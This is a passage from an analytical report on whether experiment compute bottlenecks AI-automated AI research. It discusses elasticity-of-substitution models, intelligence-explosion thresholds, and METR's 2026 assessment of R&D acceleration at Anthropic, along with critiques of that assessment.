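A simpler curve, which rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, was often almost indistinguishable from the S-shaped curve over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A good fit to the early results therefore did not show which curve would fit the later ones.

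Some reinforcement learning can't be tested on small models, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. Epoch AI suggested that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although such training became very important for larger models.

### Alignment methods

There is less evidence on whether methods for making AI systems behave as people intend carry over from small models to large ones. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found methods that still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the one method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no significant difference. If a kind of bad behaviour appears only in more capable models, researchers can't test a remedy for it on small ones.

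A company can avoid part of this problem by experimenting on the large model itself, as Chen and colleagues did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This does not help with changes to the main training.

### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies compares predictions with full-size results for a fair sample of methods. A large AI company could do this by choosing 20 methods at random from those its researchers had tried on small models, including ones they had rejected. It would use the small runs to predict how much each method would help a large model, then test all 20 in near-frontier experiments.

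Checking whether small experiments predict what works in large models requires results for the rejected methods too. Companies learn how promising ideas perform in larger models by trying them, but they seldom learn how the rejected ones would have performed.

If each experiment were a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's training run, all 20 would occupy 100,000 chips for about 72 days. Few organisations could afford that. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues used such small models largely because they were short of compute.

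Existing evidence suggests that small runs can rule out many bad ideas, but large runs still have to confirm the good ones. Los Alamos used its tests with substitute metals in a similar way. If small runs predicted nearly all the results of large ones correctly, companies could do most of their research with small experiments, whereas if the predictions were little better than chance, they would have to test every serious idea at close to full size.

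Suppose 10 ideas out of 100 would help a large model, and small runs make eight of those 10 look useful, along with 18 of the other 90. A company would then need 26 large experiments instead of 100, but it would miss two good ideas.

The company would also have to test the successful ideas together. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the improvements' separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the improvements produced a 7.9-fold gain.

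Whitfill and Wu got two conflicting answers from the same data. One answer assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and the test would also provide evidence about that assumption.

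## How far more thinking can replace compute

If a company had a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips for experiments, the speedup in its research would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. They have estimated it many times for factories and whole economies, but it is much harder to measure for AI research.

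### A formula with two inputs

The usual starting point is the CES production function, named after its constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *L* is research labour (human and AI together) and *K* is experiment compute. All three are multiples of their present values, so today each equals 1. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) follows from it:

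σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula takes a simpler form, called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = L^a·K^(1 − a)

Suppose compute stays fixed at 1 while labour grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With *a* at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, however many researchers are added. The table gives the pace for other values, with *a* still at 0.5.

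| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very negative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

The ceiling also depends heavily on *a*. With ρ at −0.2, it is about 8 if *a* is one third and more than 400 if *a* is 0.7.

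In the Cobb-Douglas case, *a* should equal labour's share of research spending if companies spend efficiently. If *a* is 0.55, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the pace, and there is no ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) used 0.7, roughly labour's share of all American spending on research and development, which would give a fivefold speed-up. But AI research uses unusually expensive equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would give a speed-up of only 2.2 times.

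### When better AI supplies the labour

In automated research, the research itself increases labour, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Whitfill and Wu worked out under what conditions this loop would keep accelerating without extra chips. In their model, *Y* is research effort rather than pace. β still measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in the compute-only model, but λ now measures how strongly research effort speeds up discovery.

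If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when λ is greater than β. In the Cobb-Douglas case, *a* times λ must be greater than β, which is harder to achieve. If σ is below 1, the acceleration always ends unless ideas become easier to find over time. In that case, progress would accelerate with human researchers alone, which Whitfill and Wu thought implausible.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, if labour were the only input, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. In the Cobb-Douglas case, however, progress would keep accelerating only if *a* were above 0.72, so both 0.55 and 0.7 would be too low. A shortage of compute can therefore stop an intelligence explosion even when the formula has no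 ceiling.

These estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the range of likely values includes some at which progress would slow even if labour were the only input.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much progress each mix of labour and compute produced, so they looked at what companies bought. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, about 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5, and the same amount when σ is 0.

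The data covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The 27 yearly observations recorded staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Chip time had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. The estimated σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

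They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

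The same purchases can support both answers. In a made-up example, a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of chip time falls by three quarters. The company responds by using 36 times as much compute for experiments and making its largest training runs 36 times as large.

The company bought 36 times as much raw compute when the price fell fourfold, a very strong response that gives a σ of about 2.6. If we instead measure compute in near-frontier experiments, the price rose, because each experiment now needs 36 times the compute at a quarter of the price and so costs nine times as much. The company still runs exactly as many experiments per researcher as before, so it did not replace any experiments with labour, and σ is 0.

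The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Even if researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of full size, the estimate doesn't change as long as that fraction stays the same. It would change if the fraction had been shrinking over the years. Future AI systems could also loosen the limit if they were better than people at predicting large runs from small ones.

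The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's other research used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, it could distort both answers. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate of −0.10 depends on how staff numbers changed.

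Whitfill and Wu also tried other time periods, wage data and methods. Their estimates of σ never exceeded 0.13 with near-frontier experiments and ranged from 0.89 to 2.77 with raw compute. They described the results as similar in kind, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1 and would make labour and compute weak complements. That estimate came from a different way of calculating the price of compute.

### How low is the ceiling?

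Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lacked good data on AI research, so it used evidence from other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital (such as machines and buildings). If AI research is similar, the ceiling is below 6. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of compute would end any acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

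Epoch AI had two other reasons to expect thinking and compute to be complements. Of the areas of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each about three- to fourfold a year. Scientists had also already automated much of their programming and laboratory work without causing an explosion of discoveries. Epoch AI acknowledged that this evidence was weak and that σ might be 1 or more in AI research.

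Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ were a poor guide to AI research. He had heard that they ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings between about 2 and 100. The estimates typically came from settings where labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, while automation could increase research labour many thousandfold.

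The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. A company that could improve its researchers this much might learn far more from each experiment.

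Davidson also argued that labour replaces capital more easily over long periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. In a factory this can take decades, but Davidson thought fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might still need experiments to find out which new methods work, so the change could take longer than he expected.

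He also argued that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same number of chips. But the improvement also lets the company train a more capable model in its largest run. Whitfill and Wu point out, as do Chan and colleagues, that the gain cancels out if experiments have to keep up with that model.

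Davidson answered that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but a weaker one against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the decline in experiments.

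Davidson considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a company with unlimited labour could improve every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop bad ones early. He therefore put ρ between −0.2 and 0. Some researchers are less optimistic. The five whom Forethought interviewed guessed that 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. With *a* at 0.5, those guesses imply a σ of roughly 0.5 to 0.93, and most of that range is below Davidson's.

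His last argument was that a company needs only one way to improve AI without relying on large experiments. It might extrapolate from small runs, give existing models better tools, or have models generate their own training data. If any of these worked well, AI researchers could concentrate on it.

Davidson concluded that compute was unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The formula partly supports him. With ten times the labour, the pace rises 2.8-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2-fold if ρ is 0, a small difference. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is three times as high at a ρ of 0 as at −0.2, although even at −0.2 it rises tenfold. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software would become 100,000 times as efficient within a year without more hardware.

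### Models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and looked for a test that did not require a full formula for research. They asked how much a small improvement in AI has to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measured improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

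By their rough calculation, each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Even if Anthropic's employees were right about how much AI had sped up their own work, the actual figure since early 2025 was about 9%. They expected the figure to rise as AI improved. But if labour and compute are complements, the figure would eventually fall again, because better AI researchers would have too few experiments to work with.

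Cunningham and colleagues also described a limit that would remain even if thinking could replace every experiment. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version of this limit, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run, so AI researchers could discover excellent methods that their company could not use until it got more training compute.

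*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can. AI can improve by taking on more tasks or by doing more work per chip on tasks it can already do. Tadepalli showed that an intelligence explosion requires both. If AI only becomes more efficient, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If it only takes on more tasks, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

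In this model, tasks are complements, but the ceiling on research rises as AI takes over more of them. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labour would allow about 6 times as much research if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370 times as much if it could do 90%. The ceiling that compute imposes might rise in a similar way. If researchers found ways to do more of their work without experiments, *a*, which is fixed in the simple formula, would rise.

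Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli cautioned that the data were too uncertain to treat this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about how fast AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, and uncertainty about σ for only 2%.

In Tadepalli's model, σ describes how well research tasks can replace one another, and "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so the 2% does not mean that a shortage of experiments matters little.

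All these formulas also treat labour as easy to add without limit. The economist Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If they do this badly, a million copies add much less than a million times the labour of one.

### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

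DeepSeek seems to offer a natural experiment, in which outside events change one input and researchers can observe the result. American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips, yet Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. If DeepSeek's researchers made up for the missing chips with better ideas, labour may be a good substitute for compute.

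However, the research behind a cheap final training run can still be expensive. Like MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek may have used most of its research compute on work other than the final run, including many experiments.

DeepSeek also had the advantage of following OpenAI, which had already shown that a model could learn to reason through long chains of steps. DeepSeek therefore knew which direction was worth exploring. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out that it was unclear whether DeepSeek's success came from a new model design or better training data. To the extent that DeepSeek learned from other companies' methods or models, it also benefited from the compute those companies had used.

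Even a perfect comparison would not be enough to estimate σ precisely. Suppose DeepSeek had the same researchers as a rival but a tenth of the experiment compute. With *a* at 0.5, it would progress at 24% of the rival's pace if σ were 0.71, 28% if σ were 0.83, and 32% if σ were 1. These values imply very different ceilings, but nobody can measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to tell them apart. If σ were near zero, DeepSeek would progress at only 10% of the rival's pace. Its success is therefore some evidence against the most extreme form of the compute view, but little evidence for or against the milder forms.

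### Measuring σ with an experiment

A randomized experiment could avoid most of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues proposed that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. In the simplest version, some teams would get extra labour, some extra compute, some both and some neither. The results would show how much each input adds by itself, and whether extra labour is worth more to teams that also have extra compute.

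Such an experiment would be expensive because each team would need its own staff and chips for long enough to make measurable progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggested reducing the cost by using AI agents instead of people. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

The managers would have to guess very precisely. With *a* at 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 47% if it is 2.58. A hundredfold increase would make the differences obvious, multiplying the pace by 2, 10 or 35. A company could increase the number of AI agents on a team that much, though not the number of people.

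Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials, but nobody appears to have published one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted from companies.

Some existing tests come close to measuring σ. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts the same budget of 40 GPU-hours per problem. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert with less than half as much chip time, so better judgement did replace some compute. But they did not vary labour and compute independently, so their results can't be used to calculate σ.

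*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI researcher must generate data, train models and evaluate them within a fixed budget. Experimenters can change the budget without changing anything else. If they also varied the number or ability of the AI researchers, they could measure the effects of both inputs.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that such experiments probably won't show much in the next year or two. Today's agents can't do all of AI research, so adding more of them soon stops helping, which may not be true of later systems. METR (2026) describes the same pattern, in which agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. An experiment with today's agents could therefore make labour look like a worse substitute for compute than it will eventually be.

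An affordable experiment could also err in the opposite direction, by making labour look like a better substitute for compute than it is at full size. The experiment would have to use small models, on which the agents could run plenty of tests. That would skew the result if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

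## What measured speed-ups at AI companies show

No AI company has published an experiment that varies labour and compute separately, so the best evidence about real research comes from measuring how fast a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with most of the increase due to AI. The contribution of extra experiment compute is harder to estimate because Anthropic has kept the relevant figures private.

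### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

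METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

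Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz pointed out that adding recent internal Anthropic models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

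METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and the best models already get many of them right. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster than it was.

METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the total speed-up is 1.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes contributed in late 2025, when progress first sped up, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

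### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and several intermediate measurements. METR cautioned that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation.

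*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR had found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written article, says that METR's finding covered experiment compute as well. Neither article gives METR's reasons.

That could mean that Anthropic's researchers can keep speeding up with the chips they have, which would support the view that AI experiments need little compute. Or it could mean that Anthropic expects to get enough extra chips to keep up with its researchers, in which case compute could still be limiting how fast research goes.

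METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this speed-up was about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

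Her calculation starts from the idea that a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Suppose they used to supply a fraction *s* of it. To double the total, they have to improve faster by a factor of

x = 1 + 1/s

*x* is 2.5 if *s* is two thirds, and 3 if *s* is a half. Cotra thought 2.5 to 3 was reasonable, but widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it were uncertain. METR's finding about training compute supports this step, although nobody outside Anthropic knows the value of *s* there.

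Next, she worked out how much labour it would take to improve algorithms that much faster, using the Cobb-Douglas formula from the previous section with equal weights for labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute has only followed its old trend, labour has to rise by a factor of *x*², or 4 to 9. This estimate depends on the formula, the weights and the trend in compute. For example, if labour and compute are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, the same improvement takes 5 to 22 times the labour.

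Finally, Cotra allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. In the past, growth in staff and compute roughly offset this, keeping progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, but Anthropic's human staff is still growing at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at double its former speed. Cotra thought that after several months the uplift might have to be about 10. She called the figure very uncertain and said substantially more or less was plausible.

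An uplift of 10 here means AI helps as much as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many employees, who would have to divide the work and coordinate with one another.

### Staff reports and lines of code

Cotra's figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. In March, the median answer to a company survey was 4x. At the time, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even 4x very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast.

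Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it was of little use for judging the level of risk, because it had too few respondents, too few answer choices and poorly framed questions. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

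Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to estimate the uplift from what Anthropic's staff produced instead of what they reported. In the second quarter of 2026 they added eight times as much code per person per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa used the formula

U = M^β

*U* is the researcher's uplift, *M* is the increase in code, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and β is 0.5, *U* is about 2.8.

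This is the Cobb-Douglas case again, with code and other work as the two inputs. Kwa's estimate of *U* is also close to 3 if the inputs are strong complements or close substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers gain little from extra code and spend less time writing it, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. A speed-up of about 4 times is enough if they are close substitutes, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding.

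The quality of the code makes more difference. AI probably helps most with unimportant code, and allowing for this reduced the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. Kwa roughly guessed that it was 1.8 times as long, which would reduce the estimate further, to about 2. Researchers may also be writing things they would not have bothered with before, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Anthropic said that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

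Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 times from coding tools alone, though not everyone at METR agreed. The figure excludes any help with other work. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

The table separates estimates of how much AI helps researchers from estimates of how much faster the whole company progresses.

| 2026 | Estimate | What it measures |
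|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | Researchers' uplift, from a survey of Anthropic staff |
| April | Well short of 2 | Overall progress, according to Anthropic |
| July | 2.5 | Researchers' uplift from coding tools, according to Kwa |
| August | Just below 2 | Overall progress, from Anthropic's private risk report |
| November | 1.9 | Overall progress, from METR's benchmark comparison |
| November | About 10 | Researchers' uplift, according to Cotra |
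| November | About 12 | Researchers' uplift, from informal staff reports |

Under the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is near the bottom of METR's range. Cotra's figure is higher than Kwa's partly because Kwa's is for the spring, and Anthropic's models improved over the summer. Cotra also assumed that Anthropic's researchers worked without unusual growth in experiment compute, which raised her figure.

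### Tadepalli's reply

That assumption is doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the essay about slow corporations:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

*L* is research labour and *C* is the compute used for research and development. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. More good ideas would be waiting to be tested, so each extra chip would be worth more to the company. If chips still cost the same, the company gains by adding them until *C* has also risen fourfold.

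Labour then multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute multiplies it by 4^0.45, or 1.87. Together they make progress four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of this gain comes from labour and 45% from compute, and the split is the same for any uplift. If the same split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, then AI accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and compute for 36%. The other 20% has other causes.

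Remarks by the staff METR interviewed fit this account. In the quotations Barlark reproduces, one said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said AI let researchers try many more experiments at the same time. A third reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Running more experiments at once takes more chips, unless the experiments get smaller or the chips were idle before.

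The calculation depends heavily on the price of extra compute. Anthropic has to buy or rent more chips, or divert them from training and paying customers, and both may become more expensive as it needs more. The table uses the same formula and fourfold uplift to show how the result changes if the price of the last chips added rises each time research compute doubles.

| Price rise per doubling | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
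|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 57% | 23% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 64% | 16% |

The claim that AI was responsible for less than half is weak, because AI's share passes half once the price rises by about 15% per doubling. The claim that compute contributed something is much better supported. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculated that AI's contribution would outweigh compute's by 80 to 20 only if the price rose about 2.5 times per doubling. If labour and compute are complements, the company has even more reason to expand both together.

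Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. In the fourfold example, it would have had to increase research compute only about 1.5-fold to get the same 80-to-20 ratio at a constant price. Tadepalli doubted that a leading AI company would fall so far short after a year, since how to divide compute is one of its most important decisions.

The formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, but Epoch AI has estimated that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If labour's weight were a third, AI's share at a constant price would fall to 27%.

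Some of the disagreement with METR may be about how to credit the gain. Anthropic might have bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers productive enough to use them. METR could then reasonably credit AI with the whole gain, because neither increase would have happened without it. But predicting what would happen if chips ran short requires separating AI's contribution from that of compute. Tadepalli argued that a large contribution from compute would make legal limits on research compute more effective.

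The reply also changes Cotra's result. She squared the speed-up in algorithms because she assumed labour had to produce it without unusual growth in compute. If compute grew in proportion to labour, a speed-up of 2 to 3 would need only 2 to 3 times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 falls within that range, and an uplift of 12 would look far too high.

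### Did experiment compute grow faster?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interpreted METR's result differently. He wrote that growth in labour had accelerated but growth in compute had not, so extra labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a chip shortage. He concluded that this ruled out the strongest versions of the view that compute is the bottleneck, though he still thought it could become one later.

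Tadepalli's calculation requires research compute to have grown faster than its old trend. A company's compute can grow very quickly without exceeding its old trend. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If research had always received the same share of a budget that quadrupled every year, research compute would have grown rapidly, but that growth would not explain why progress sped up. The totals also include the cost of serving customers, which may have grown faster or slower than research spending.

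METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic could have increased the compute used to train its main models at the usual rate while moving many more chips to experiments.

### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye's InnovationEval tested whether AI agents can invent a training technique, and experiment compute was not the main obstacle. The best agent had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and used some of it to repeat almost identical runs, but it achieved only 15% of the human-made method's gain.

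This is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. People at Anthropic choose the ideas, and AI helps them write the code and run more tests, whereas the agents in InnovationEval had to find the idea themselves. Researchers who have good ideas and can code them quickly with AI will soon need more chips, but an agent with poor ideas can't make good use of the chips it has.

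The test therefore gives little support to either side of the argument about compute. It supports the third view's claim about research judgement, since people still have to decide what to try. If agents learn to come up with better ideas, a shortage of chips might matter more.

### How the results bear on the three views

The strictest compute view, in which labour has no effect, can explain METR's result only if Anthropic's experiment compute grew much faster after October 2025. If that compute stayed on its old trend, some milder versions are also hard to reconcile with the result. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour can at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, while Cotra's first step requires an increase to 2.5 to 3 times. An elasticity of 0.71 raises the limit to 5.7 times, which is enough for that step, but a shortage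 of compute could still stop the acceleration later.

The view that experiments need little compute fits METR's result best if researchers ran many more useful tests without a matching increase in chips. The third view is harder to test with a doubling because, by Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible if the steps that did not speed up took no more than half the original time. Long training runs could take up a third of the original research cycle and barely show in METR's figures, but later limit progress to three times its original speed. Researchers could also learn more from each run, which Amdahl's law doesn't count.

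A few internal figures would help to separate the three.

| Unpublished figure | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Compute used for experiments each quarter since early 2024 | Whether it grew faster after October 2025, as Tadepalli's calculation requires |
| Time that experiments spend waiting for chips | A growing queue would support the compute view |
| Number and size of experiments per researcher | Many more small tests on the same chips would support the view that experiments are cheap |
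| Time spent waiting for a run to finish before making the next decision | A rising share of the research cycle would support the third view |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Whether algorithms really improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. A snapshot can't show whether growth has sped up. To show that, Anthropic would have to release comparable figures from before October 2025 and count experiments separately from final training runs.

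The opening of a new data centre could provide another test, because it adds a large number of chips within a few weeks while the staff and their AI tools stay almost the same. If Anthropic gave many of those chips to experiments and its algorithms then improved faster, the shortage of compute had been slowing its research. If the queue of experiments disappeared but algorithms improved no faster, something else had been limiting progress.
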